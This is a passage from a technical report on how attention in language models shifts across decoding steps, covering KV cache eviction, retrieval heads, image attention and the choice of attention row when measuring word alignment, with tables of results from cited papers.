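*SnapKV* compares averages of 128 rows with each other, whereas *DeferKV* compares single rows with a long average. Averages tend to agree more closely than single rows do. Suppose half the variation in each row is shared by all queries and half is specific to that row's query. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation is 0.5 between two single rows, 0.70 between a single row and an average of 128 others, and 0.99 between two averages of 128 rows. Neighbouring queries in a real model resemble each other, so averaging raises the correlation less than in this example, but the same model could easily produce both a high overlap between windows and a moderate one between rows.

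Averaging attention over several prompt queries gives a steadier heat map than using a single query, but it can't remove a difference from the decode queries that all the prompt queries share. On GovReport with Qwen3-8B, the first decode query alone tracked later attention better than the average of the last 32 prompt queries did. A heat map that pools the end of the prompt may therefore misrepresent attention during the rest of the answer.

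The agreement measures also miss some things. Kim and Park used four of the five measures below in one test of their eviction method.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap or recall | Membership of the top k | The size of the weights and their order within the top k |
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | The whole distribution | Changes among other tokens when a sink holds most of the weight |
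| Spearman correlation | The ranking of all tokens | Changes at the top, because barely attended tokens are far more numerous |
| Retained attention | The later weight that falls on the kept tokens | The size and direction of the value vectors |
| KL divergence of outputs | Next-token probabilities with and without eviction | Which tokens and heads caused the change |

If one query gives token A 90% of its attention and token B 1%, and the next query reverses them, the heat map looks completely different, but recall doesn't change if both tokens are in the top 512 both times. Recall can also fall for trivial reasons, because tokens near rank 512 often have almost equal weights and may swap places. It also depends on prompt length. Picking 512 tokens at random gives an expected recall of 0.26 from 2,000 tokens and 0.05 from 10,000.

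Attention sinks affect Jensen–Shannon similarity more than overlap scores. If two queries both give the first token 80% of their attention and divide the rest among entirely different tokens, their similarity is still 0.8. The part of the prompt that DeferKV compares includes the first token, so sinks probably raise its similarity scores. They may also raise overlap scores a little. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) describes many cached tokens as useful only for a limited phase of generation, whereas sinks, delimiters and other structural tokens can stay useful for much longer. Part of the stability may therefore come from the tokens that reveal least about an answer's content.

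Retained attention accounts for the size of the attention weights, but not for the value vectors they multiply. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV* (a different method from the similarly named *Moment-KV*), evicted all but 128 of 4,096 tokens from LLaMA-3-8B's cache. The evicted tokens held less than 8% of the attention on average, but removing them changed the attention output by over 20%. Their combined contribution was nearly perpendicular to that of the kept tokens, so increasing the kept tokens' weights couldn't make up for the loss. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) partly corrects for this by multiplying a token's average future attention by the length of its value vector. According to the paper, this product measures the token's direct contribution, not the exact effect of removing it.

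An average over heads can hide large changes in a few of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, a rise of 0.056 in average similarity could mean that every head shifted slightly, or that 57 heads went from no agreement to perfect agreement while the rest stayed the same. The two cases may be equally good for compression, but the difference matters for interpretation because a claim can rest on a small group of heads, like the 122 that Sen Sharma and colleagues linked to a model's next subtask. Researchers who study such a group need to measure its agreement separately.

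### Bad stretches within a good average

In *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the stability assumption while Llama-3.1-8B summarised a government report. They scored each token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. They selected half the cache using a single earlier query, then measured that half's share of the total score at each later step.

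The selection held 92% on average. At the worst step it held 34%, and in 89 cases it held less than half, which is worse than expected from a random selection. The sharp drops were concentrated between about steps 150 and 320 of the summary. Averaging the scores over 32 earlier queries reduced the 89 cases to 65, but the worst value was still 33%. Across six datasets, the worst value for the averaged selection ranged from 28% to 47%.

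Feng and colleagues got better results by taking each token's highest score over the 32 queries and raising very low scores to a minimum. The worst value rose from below half to 61%. Some tokens that mattered later had probably scored high for only one or two of the earlier queries, so averaging gave them low scores.

These drops matter when explaining a single statement in an answer. If the model wrote the statement during one of them, a heat map from the end of the prompt could leave out most of what the model was attending to, even if the map matches the answer well overall. Long reasoning makes this harder because, as Liao, Wang and colleagues found in *G-KV* (2025), tokens can lose attention and regain it later.

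### What good compression implies for interpretation

When a model performs well after eviction, the remaining keys and values were enough for the task. The attention used to select them may still have been a poor guide to what the model needed, since a large enough cache can make up for poor selection. With 64 tokens kept per layer, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.83 on LongBench with SnapKV and 43.97 with DeferKV. With 1,024 tokens, the scores were 48.75 and 49.04, close to the full cache's 49.77. The difference between prompt and decode queries presumably didn't shrink as the budget grew, but the larger cache had room for the tokens that SnapKV had ranked too low.

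Good performance after eviction also doesn't show that the evicted tokens had no influence on the answer. Eviction usually happens after prefill, when information from each prompt token may already have reached later ones. If a system evicts "France" from "The capital of France is", the model may still answer "Paris", because earlier layers have copied the relevant information to "is". Deleting the word from the prompt before prefill, by contrast, would probably change the answer.

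Many eviction methods also select tokens separately for each head, as Galim and colleagues point out, whereas prompt compression removes the same tokens from every layer and head. A token can therefore be missing from most heads' caches but still available to the one head that uses it. A heat map that averages over heads might show little attention to that token, so a good score after eviction would not show that the map is accurate.

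## How attention moves during long answers and reasoning

Attention measured at the end of the prompt can't include attention to the model's own text, because the model hasn't written any yet. If a reasoning model then writes 8,000 tokens about a 200-token problem, it generated over 97% of the tokens in its last attention row. Over thousands of steps, a token can lose attention and regain it, and the heads that retrieve information can change.

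### Tokens that lose attention and regain it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, measured how long tokens go without attention while reasoning models solve maths problems. They count a token as active at a step if its attention weight exceeds a low threshold, such as 0.0001. The recurrence interval is the number of steps from one active step to the next, and they track each token's longest interval so far, the maximum recurrence interval (MRI):

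MRI(t) = max[MRI(t − 1), TS(t) − TS(t − 1)]

TS(t) is the latest step, up to step t, at which the token was active. A token active at steps 10, 11 and 60 has intervals of 1 and 49, so its MRI is 49.

Over 90% of tokens had an MRI above 1, which the paper counts as regaining attention after a gap. This is a weak test, since an MRI of 2 means only that the token fell below the threshold for a single step. The threshold is also lenient. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity* and found that 0.0001 roughly separates the half of tokens with more attention from the rest at each step. A token with an even chance of landing in either half at each step would almost certainly pass the test, although its longest interval over 8,000 steps would typically be only about a dozen steps.

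The long intervals are better evidence. In one model, whose answers reached 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had an MRI below 175, so the other 20% went at least 175 steps without attention and then regained it. In the example Zhang and colleagues examined, the tokens that regained attention included conditions stated in the problem and intermediate results from the model's reasoning. A heat map from any step inside such a gap would show these tokens as unimportant.

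Their eviction method, which delays removing a token in case it receives attention again, also did better than methods that don't wait. With the cache compressed by half, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.7% using the full cache. At the same compression, the model scored 62.2% with *H2O*, which ranks tokens by accumulated attention, and 66.3% with a method that uses only the current step's attention.

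Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in the attention maps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers of 28 heads, on 100 competition problems. In 20% to 25% of the maps, some tokens receive high attention for a while, then the attention fades and does not return. They call these milestone tokens. When the model converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, for example, three tokens from its early working received high attention until it stated the result as (3, π/2). Attention then moved to two tokens in that statement, and the final answer attended only to those two. Hu and colleagues compare milestones to lemmas in a proof, which later steps can use without going back to the derivation.

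Another 1% to 2% of the maps contained "phoenix" tokens, which became active again after more than 128 inactive steps. Almost all of these tokens were in the prompt. Over 70% of the maps showed neither pattern, because their heads attended mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. An average over all heads would therefore mostly reflect heads without milestones.

The two papers count different things when they report how often tokens regain attention, which may be why they seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues give a percentage of tokens, using a numerical threshold, whereas Hu and colleagues give a percentage of attention maps, which they judged by eye. The models also differ. Those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often check or revise earlier steps, so they may need to return to old text more often. Hu and colleagues' method, RaaS, keeps the whole prompt but evicts the generated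 tokens that have been inactive the longest. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the distilled Llama model, the GSM8K score fell from 74.7% to 39.9%, so that model probably did need some of the evicted tokens again. However, they were testing a competitor's method, and the same model's score on harder problems fell only from 62.0% to 58.2%.

### Fixed and changing retrieval heads

A retrieval head attends to the part of the context that the model is copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found such heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to repeat a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. A head scores a hit if its most-attended token lies in the hidden sentence and is identical to the token being generated. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the sentence's tokens that it hits.

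Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called every head that averaged above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified. When the researchers masked the top 50, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50, whereas masking random heads lowered scores much less.

This produces one fixed list per model, but even in the original results, the heads on it weren't all active at once. In a version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads were active in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain parts of the hidden sentence, such as "eating a sandwich".

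In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same copying rule separately at each step. The heads that make a hit at a step are that step's dynamic retrieval heads. For the hidden text, they used random identifiers, which the models couldn't have memorised. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 13 dynamic retrieval heads per step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads were dynamic retrieval heads at least once.

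Lin and colleagues compared each step's heads with a fixed list of the 20 best, using the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged between 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the model. The similarity between consecutive steps' heads was 0.28 to 0.51. When they extended the fixed list to 100 heads, its similarity to each step's heads fell, so they concluded that the dynamic heads aren't just rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

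The figures for 100 heads suggest the opposite. Jaccard similarity cannot reach 1 when two sets differ in size, so even if 13 dynamic heads all belong to a list of 100, the similarity is only 0.13. The last column below gives the maximum possible similarity for each model.

| Model | Dynamic heads per step | Similarity to top 20 | Similarity to top 100 | Ceiling for top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
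| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 0.351 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 0.313 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 0.208 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

All five models are close to the ceiling, so nearly all of the retrieval heads active at a typical step come from the top 100. By the same calculation, a list of only the top 20 misses about a third of the active heads. The active heads change from step to step, but mostly within a fixed pool, and most of the top 100 are inactive at any given step.

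The all-or-nothing score probably exaggerates the turnover as well. If a head gives the correct token a weight of 0.31 and another token 0.30, a tiny change in these weights can change the head's score from 1 to 0.

Lin and colleagues used masking to test whether the heads active at a step matter for that step's output. They ran each step once to find the dynamic heads, discarded the token, masked those heads and ran the step again. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads, on average, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the dynamic heads almost completely eliminated retrieval, whereas masking fixed or random heads caused failures in only some conditions.

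In a further test, the researchers masked a growing number of dynamic heads. Other heads took over, including about five to seven from the fixed top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 dynamic heads were masked. The comparison favours the dynamic heads because the researchers selected them by checking which heads were copying the correct token at that step. One wrong character in the identifier also counts as complete failure. The tests nevertheless show that a head with a modest average score can be essential at a particular step.

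Lin and colleagues got similar masking results on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine several facts to answer a question. They scored heads there by the share of attention on the relevant facts, leaving out attention sinks and recent tokens. They also used retrieval heads to choose which passages a model could read, and predicting those heads again at each step didn't always help. With five heads, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.559 when the heads were predicted at each step and 0.510 when they were fixed. With ten heads the scores were 0.388 and 0.377, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better.

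### Attention to images over time

Multimodal models convert an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens and place them in the prompt beside the text, so researchers can track the share of attention on the image as the model generates an answer. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked this share in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on four sets of visual reasoning problems. Averaged over all layers, heads and answers, the image's share peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while the share on generated text kept rising. The highest attention weight on any image token, across all heads and layers, also declined. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rise and decline on four benchmarks.

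*Look on Demand* (2026) attributes the decline to dilution by the growing text. But dilution never raises a share of attention, so the initial rise must come from changing queries.

A single answer can look very different from the average curve. *VisionPulse* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots the image's share of attention at each step while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking works out where a door is in relation to a brown square. The share was negligible at the first generated token, "So", and during phrases such as "Let's check the options". When the model mentioned a handle, the share rose and attention concentrated on the part of the image showing the handle, which a heat map from the first prediction would not have shown.

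Xu and colleagues then built a method that reselects image tokens at every step. Accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed almost unchanged with at most 5% of the image tokens available at a time. Accuracy was considerably lower with a method that used the same kind of attention score in the same layer but selected tokens only once, during prefill.

In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) tested the link between words and image attention more systematically. They gave four models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and prompted them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using sentences with a fixed format. The format let the researchers group tokens by role, such as the words introducing the fruit, the fruit's name and the maths answer.

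Attention to the image peaked when the models generated the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the maths answer. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks switched order too. On a chart-reading task with two questions, attention to the image rose twice, once for each answer. Dilution can't explain these peaks either.

Gupta and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads, then subtracted each input's mean over all steps and answers. An input that receives a constant share of attention therefore appears as zero, so their plots show when attention to an input changes but not how much attention it receives.

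### What happens when the image is blocked

Gupta and colleagues also blocked attention to the image at particular steps. Direct blocking cuts only the link from the current query to the image, so image information can still reach the query through text tokens that collected it earlier. Full blocking also cuts the links from those tokens. The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

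| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Direct, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Full, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Full, at the introductory words | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The models therefore needed the image when naming the fruit but not a few words earlier. Accuracy didn't fall to zero under full blocking because the models could still guess common fruits, such as apples and bananas, or correct themselves in later words. The smallest model often gave a word from the puzzle instead of a fruit, as in "fruit in the image is money". This happened more often under direct blocking, so the model scored lower there than under full blocking.

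The timing of extra attention also matters. In a task that compares an image with a slightly wrong caption, 21.3% of the larger LLaVA model's answers were fully correct. That share rose to 49.8% when the researchers boosted attention to the image or the caption at the word where each was relevant, but fell to 8.6% when they boosted attention to the image throughout.

Sammani and Deligiannis tested the long-term trend by deleting all image tokens from the cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. On WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3% with the image available throughout, 64.6% when they deleted it after 50 tokens and 71.7% after 200. They conclude that models depend on the image mainly early in generation.

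Some of this recovery occurs simply because more answers have ended before a later deletion, so it can't affect them. On HallusionBench, for example, answers by Qwen3-VL-4B averaged only 109 tokens, so a deletion after 200 tokens changed few of them. But on LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51.6% with the image, 27.9% with deletion after 50 tokens and only 47.5% with deletion after 300. Some answers therefore probably depended on the image long after average attention to it had declined.

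### How unevenly steps need distant context

Attention shares don't measure how much a prediction benefits from the tokens attended to. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Attention*, measured that benefit by running each step twice from the same history. One run could attend to the whole text and the other only to the first four tokens and the latest 2,048. The gain at a step is

g = log p(full) − log p(local)

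where p is the probability that each run gives to the actual next token. They then trained a small network to predict, from the state after the local run, which steps would gain most.

In Qwen3-1.7B, access to distant text at the 10% of positions this network ranked highest gained 0.144 nats per token, averaged over the whole text. Within those positions, the gain averaged 1.44 nats, which multiplies the probability of the next token by about four. Extending access to the top 40% raised the whole-text average only to 0.150. The paper's comparison with random selection implies that full access at every position would gain about 0.13 nats per token, slightly less than access at the top 10%, because distant text sometimes makes a prediction worse.

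Steps that copy specific information seem to need distant text most. When Qwen3-1.7B had to retrieve four numbers from a long document, the network selected full access for all 28 tokens that contained the numbers, but for only 36 of the other 87. On five retrieval tasks, the model scored 89.0 when the network chose about 41% of steps for full access, and 32.8 when a similar share was chosen at random.

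The requests were more frequent in summaries, where details from the source appear throughout. In one news summary, the network requested full access at 299 of 430 steps. But it also did so at 61% of steps in another summary whose entire context fit inside the local window, so there was no distant text to access. The requests therefore show only approximately when the model needed distant context, and the measured gains are better evidence.

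### When one late step is informative

For some questions, measuring attention at a single step works well if the step is late enough. In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure attention from the marker that ends a model's reasoning and begins its answer. In a sample of maths problems, the marker's query attended strongly to passages that set up the reasoning or stated key conclusions, and much less to redundant ones.

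Choi and colleagues turned this into a pruning method. Every 200 tokens, they insert a short instruction to stop thinking and summarise, followed by the end-of-thinking marker. In each layer, they average the marker's attention over heads and over the tokens of each passage. They evict tokens from the lowest-ranked passages, remove the inserted text and let the model continue.

Pruning raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six maths benchmarks from 57.9% to 63.4%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.6% to 55.9%. The Qwen model's score on AMC 2023, a maths competition, rose from 75.0% to 82.5%. The competition sets are small, and the Qwen model gained only 0.2 points on the larger MATH-500 set. Even so, removing text based on a ranking from one step did not harm accuracy, and sometimes improved it.

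This query has two advantages over one at the end of the prompt. It has access to all the reasoning so far, and it comes just before the model draws a conclusion. But the researchers created it by inserting an instruction, so it may not resemble the queries the model uses during normal reasoning.

Other methods pool attention over the whole final answer. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds up the attention each earlier token receives from all answer tokens. In a reasoning trace of over 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% of the reasoning tokens scored above the mean, while the question tokens scored consistently high. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) also sums over answer tokens, and uses labels from other language models to check whether the attention falls on correct or mistaken steps.

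Late readings can show which parts of the reasoning the final answer attends to, but not what the model attended to while writing that reasoning. In the polar-coordinates example, the final answer attended only to the stated result, so a late reading would omit the working from which the model derived it.

### Trends across answers and events at particular words

Attention to images declines gradually in most answers, but the rise at "handle" is tied to that word. Averaging many answers by token position preserves the gradual decline but can erase rises like this one, because the same kind of word comes at a different position in each answer.

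Suppose 300 answers each have 300 tokens, and in each answer the image's share of attention is 5% except at one step, where it jumps to 40%. If the jumps are spread evenly, with one at each position, the average curve is flat at about 5.1%, although every answer contains a large jump. If the jumps tend to come early, the curve has an early peak. The peak that Sammani and Deligiannis found may arise partly this way, since models often begin by describing the image.

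Averaging over the steps of one answer causes a similar problem. A token with a weight of 0.5 at one step and zero at the other 999 has the same average as a token with a weight of 0.0005 at all 1,000 steps. The reference in *DeferKV* is an average of this kind, so a query can match it closely and still miss a token that mattered for one word.

Average curves can also change because later positions include only the longer answers. Sammani and Deligiannis include a position if at least 20% of answers reach it, so the right-hand end of a curve may represent only the longest fifth. Those answers may come from harder problems, on which the model might have attended to the image differently from the start.

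Gupta and colleagues grouped tokens by role instead of position, which kept the events visible. This was easy because every answer had the same format and another language model could label the tokens. Free-form reasoning has no such template, but researchers can still group steps by what the model is generating, such as a number from the source or the name of an object in the image.

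## Matching a step's attention to the right token

Researchers who group steps by the word the model is generating must decide which attention row belongs to that word. In "The capital of France is Paris.", the attention for "Paris" could mean either the row at "is", which predicts the word, or the row at "Paris". A heat map that is off by one token can look as plausible as the intended one.

The row at "is" shows what the model attended to before it chose "Paris". The row at "Paris" shows what the model attended to once that word was in the text. The row at "Paris" can't have contributed to the choice, because the model computes it one step later. This report calls the row at "is" the output reading, because "Paris" is the model's output at that step, and the row at "Paris" the input reading. For a 500-token answer, the output reading uses steps 1 to 500 and the input reading uses steps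 2 to 501. If the model stops at a length limit, it never runs step 501, but a replay that includes the last token still computes that token's row.

*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains a drawback of the output reading with two translations of the same sentence. Suppose the translations are identical up to some point, and their next words correspond to different source words. The output reading gives both words the same row, since the model computed it before choosing either. The input reading can give them different rows.

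### Word alignment as a test

The two readings can be compared in machine translation, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Attention was also first used this way in translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a model that searches the source sentence for relevant positions each time it generates a word, and found that the resulting alignments were linguistically plausible.

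The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Annotators mark some links between words as sure (S) and a larger set, which includes the sure ones, as possible (P). If A is the set of links taken from the attention weights, the error rate is

1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

It is zero if A contains every sure link and nothing outside the possible ones, and 100% if A contains no correct links.

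Most of the models in these tests are Transformers with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The decoder has separate attention heads for the source. Each head's weights on the source tokens sum to 1 at every step, so the total attention to the source doesn't shrink as the translation grows.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found an early sign of the off-by-one problem in an older type of network. They compared the source word that received the most attention with the one chosen by a statistical alignment program. The two matched for 77.2% of words from English to German and for 72% to 78% in four other directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In the example they plotted, every link seemed to be off by one position. They had no intuitive explanation. Translations between English and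 German were good in both directions, so the output would not have revealed the problem.

Early results for Transformers were also poor. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) averaged the attention of all heads and layers and got an error rate of 66.5% from German to English and 57.0% from English to German. Combining the two directions gave 50.9%, compared with 27.0% for a standard statistical program. For French and Romanian, some of the error rates were below 50%. In the German example they examined, most of the averaged attention fell on the final punctuation mark.

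Zenkel and colleagues suspected that the difficulty arose partly because the model computes this attention without access to the target word. They added a layer trained for alignment, which cut the combined German-English error to 27.1%. They then adjusted that layer's attention weights directly to make the known target word more probable, and the error fell to 21.2%. Access to the target word evidently helps to find its counterpart, and the input reading has that access from the start.

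### Error rates by step and layer

Chen and colleagues tested the input reading on standard Transformers with six decoder layers. They averaged the heads within a layer and linked each target word to the source word with the highest weight. They took the output reading from layer 5, which earlier work had found to be best, and the input reading from layer 3. They also tried both readings with attention averaged over all six layers. The table gives error rates in percent.

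| Direction | Output reading, layer 5 | Input reading, layer 3 | Output reading, all layers | Input reading, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.3 | 20.9 | 40.9 | 54.7 |
| English to German | 36.5 | 25.7 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| French to English | 27.5 | 17.1 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| English to French | 23.6 | 16.1 | 29.8 | 46.9 |
| Romanian to English | 33.6 | 27.4 | 37.5 | 66.1 |
| English to Romanian | 35.1 | 26.0 | 35.5 | 60.4 |

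With a well-chosen layer, the input reading had 6 to 12 points less error in every direction. With all layers averaged, it did worse than the output reading in five of the six. Moving the reading by one step can therefore help or hurt, depending on the layers. The input reading's error rates in single layers show why:

| Layer | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
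| 2 | 22.7 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 55.7 | 68.5 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| 6 | 81.5 | 85.1 |

In layers 5 and 6, the most-attended source word is usually the wrong match for the input word, because attention in these layers mostly corresponds to the next word. Averaging over all six layers therefore mixes attention for two words.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) independently found the same pattern in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. When their German-English model had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", the earlier layers attended to "ein" and the later ones to "Schüler". Over five training runs, the best layer had an average error of 47.7% with the output reading and 29.8% with the input reading. Replacing each weight with the length of the vector that the head adds for that source token reduced these errors to 41.4% and 25.0%, a smaller improvement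 than changing the step gave. With eight heads per layer instead of four, the difference between the output and input readings was smaller (49.3% against 38.7%), and the input reading's error varied much more between runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested which word the decoder's vector represents at each layer. They trained a small network to convert the vector into a word embedding, then looked for the closest word in the same sentence. This recovered the input word over 98% of the time in every layer. The output word was hard to recover in the lower layers, and even in the best layer it was recovered only 83.5% of the time. That fits the alignment results, although the attention heads don't necessarily use a word just because a trained network can recover it from the vector.

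The layer where attention moves from the input word to the output word can change during training. In one model, layers 3 and 4 aligned with the input word early in training. As translation improved, layer 4 switched to the output word, and layers 1 and 2 began to align with the input word. A layer number from one model is therefore a poor guide to another. Chen and colleagues chose their layers without human annotations by training a model for each translation direction and picking the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best.

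### An advantage for the input reading

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the output reading. The researchers recorded attention while feeding the models a reference translation, so the input word is always the word that the annotators aligned, but the word the model predicts may be different. If the reference continues with "begin" where the model would have written "start", the output reading takes attention from a prediction of "start" and scores it against the alignment for "begin".

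Kobayashi and colleagues mention this advantage but don't measure it. It would disappear in a replay of an answer the model generated by always choosing its most probable token, since every token would then be the one it predicted. The gap between the readings might be smaller in such a replay, but it probably wouldn't vanish, because the switch between early and late layers doesn't depend on the model making mistakes.

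A lower alignment error also made only a modest difference to translation quality. Chen and colleagues used both readings in a translation system that must follow a dictionary. After the model writes a word, the system checks which source word it corresponds to and replaces it if the dictionary requires a different translation. This task suits the input reading because the word is already known. The BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 33.7 to 34.3 for German to English. The rise from 26.5 to 26.8 for English to German wasn't statistically significant.

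### When a wrong alignment explains a prediction

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, agree that early layers align better with the input word and final layers with the output word. They used the output word for their analysis despite its higher error rate, because they think aligning with the input word mainly shows how well the model can match a word it has been given to its source counterpart, and reveals less about how the source affects the next prediction.

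In the output reading, many target words had most of their attention on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. The error types involving these tokens made up 60.6% of all errors in the output reading and 38.7% in the input reading. In each of five trained models, at least one of the two tokens had a value vector close to zero. A head that attends to such a token adds almost nothing from the source, so the prediction depends more on the translation so far.

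"Gentlemen" is an example. The model had just received "ladies and", so it needed little information from the German to predict the next word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added small amounts of noise to the source or to the translation so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word changed. For "gentlemen", the translation so far had a large effect, and attention to the source fell largely on the end tokens. An annotator would presumably link the word to "Kollegen", so the attention counts as an error, even though it correctly indicates that the model was relying on something else.

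The noise measurements are for a single sentence. Across the whole test set, more than half the attention went to the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. This is indirect evidence for the explanation, because an English preposition can often be predicted from the words before it and a number rarely can.

The heads often gave some attention to the right source word even when the reading picked the wrong one. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the end tokens to zero and took the next-highest source word, the output reading's error fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, and the input reading's from 29.8% to 23.5%. Different treatment of these tokens may also partly explain why Chen and colleagues reported a much lower error for the output reading (33.3%) on the same language pair.

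### Alignment in today's language models

Most current language models have no separate encoder, so when they translate, the source sentence is part of the prompt, and the same heads attend to the source, the instructions and the translation so far. *Salute the Classic* (2024) plots attention averaged over the 32 layers of a language model trained further on translation. For the German sentence "Heute gehe ich in den Park", nearly every English token attended most to "in", so the average gave no usable alignment, whether each step's attention was matched to the token it took as input or the token it predicted.

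Individual heads do much better. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a small set of heads that link source and target tokens in every language model they studied. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses such heads for live speech translation with Gemma-4 E4B. The model drafts a few words, and the system accepts them only up to the point where attention moves to source words it doesn't yet treat as available. With the best eight of 336 heads, the most-attended source token was correct for 90% to 93% of aligned tokens, depending on the language. With all 336, it was correct for 66% to 68%. In a diagnostic sample, 17% of the attention fell on the source and 81% went to other parts of the prompt, including the translation already accepted.

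The paper is ambiguous about which reading it uses. It describes the general method as finding a source position for the next token, which is the output reading, but its formula takes the query at each drafted token's own position, which would be the input reading. Fuxa and Macháček don't compare the two, so the high scores don't show which is better in this kind of model.

### An untested shift in AggTruth

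Detectors of unsupported statements involve the same choice. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) try to detect when a model answering from a given passage writes something the passage doesn't support. In the simplest version, they add up each head's attention to the passage at every generated token, and a logistic regression uses these sums to classify the text. Three other versions measure how the attention is spread or how much the heads differ.

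Matys and colleagues describe a token using the attention from the following step, which is the input reading. Much like Chen and colleagues, they reason that without this shift, each token would get its predecessor's features. They present this as a hypothesis, and none of their experiments compares results with and without the shift.

A one-step shift probably changes their results very little. The detector classifies overlapping windows of eight tokens and averages the features within each window, so moving every row by one step replaces only one of the eight rows. If a head gives the passage 60% of its attention in the row that drops out and 20% in the row that replaces it, the window's average changes by just 5 percentage points. Few labels would change either, because a window counts as unsupported if any of its tokens is. An unsupported phrase of ten tokens affects 17 windows, and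 a one-token shift would mislabel one window at each end. The shift would matter most with single-token windows, which Matys and colleagues leave to future work.

To offset dilution, Matys and colleagues also include the passage's share of all tokens so far as a feature. For a 500-token passage in a 600-token prompt, this share is 83% at the start and 62.5% after 200 generated tokens. If a head attended evenly to all tokens, its total attention to the passage would show the same decline. Dividing each head's sum by the share would cancel this decline, but a logistic regression only adds up weighted features. It can use the share to shift the overall score as the answer gets longer, but it can't rescale each head separately. They don't report results without this feature either.

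On Llama-2-7B, the version that uses sums scored 66 to 72 AUROC (50 is chance) across six tests. An earlier detector, which compares attention to the whole prompt with attention to the generated text, scored 52 to 75 when Matys and colleagues retrained it. The two detectors also differ in which tokens they cover, how they combine the weights and which heads they keep, so these results don't show whether the shift or the correction for dilution made the scores steadier.

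## Averaging attention over layers and heads

After matching a decoding step to the right token, researchers still have to combine the attention rows from all the heads, and most take the mean. Each row sums to 1, so the mean row does too, and a passage's share of the mean row is the average of its shares in the separate rows.

Averaging attention weights hides differences between heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a token can have a mean weight of 0.02 because every head gives it a weight of 0.02, or because about 20 heads give it nearly all their attention while the rest give it almost none.

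### Four ways to combine the same rows

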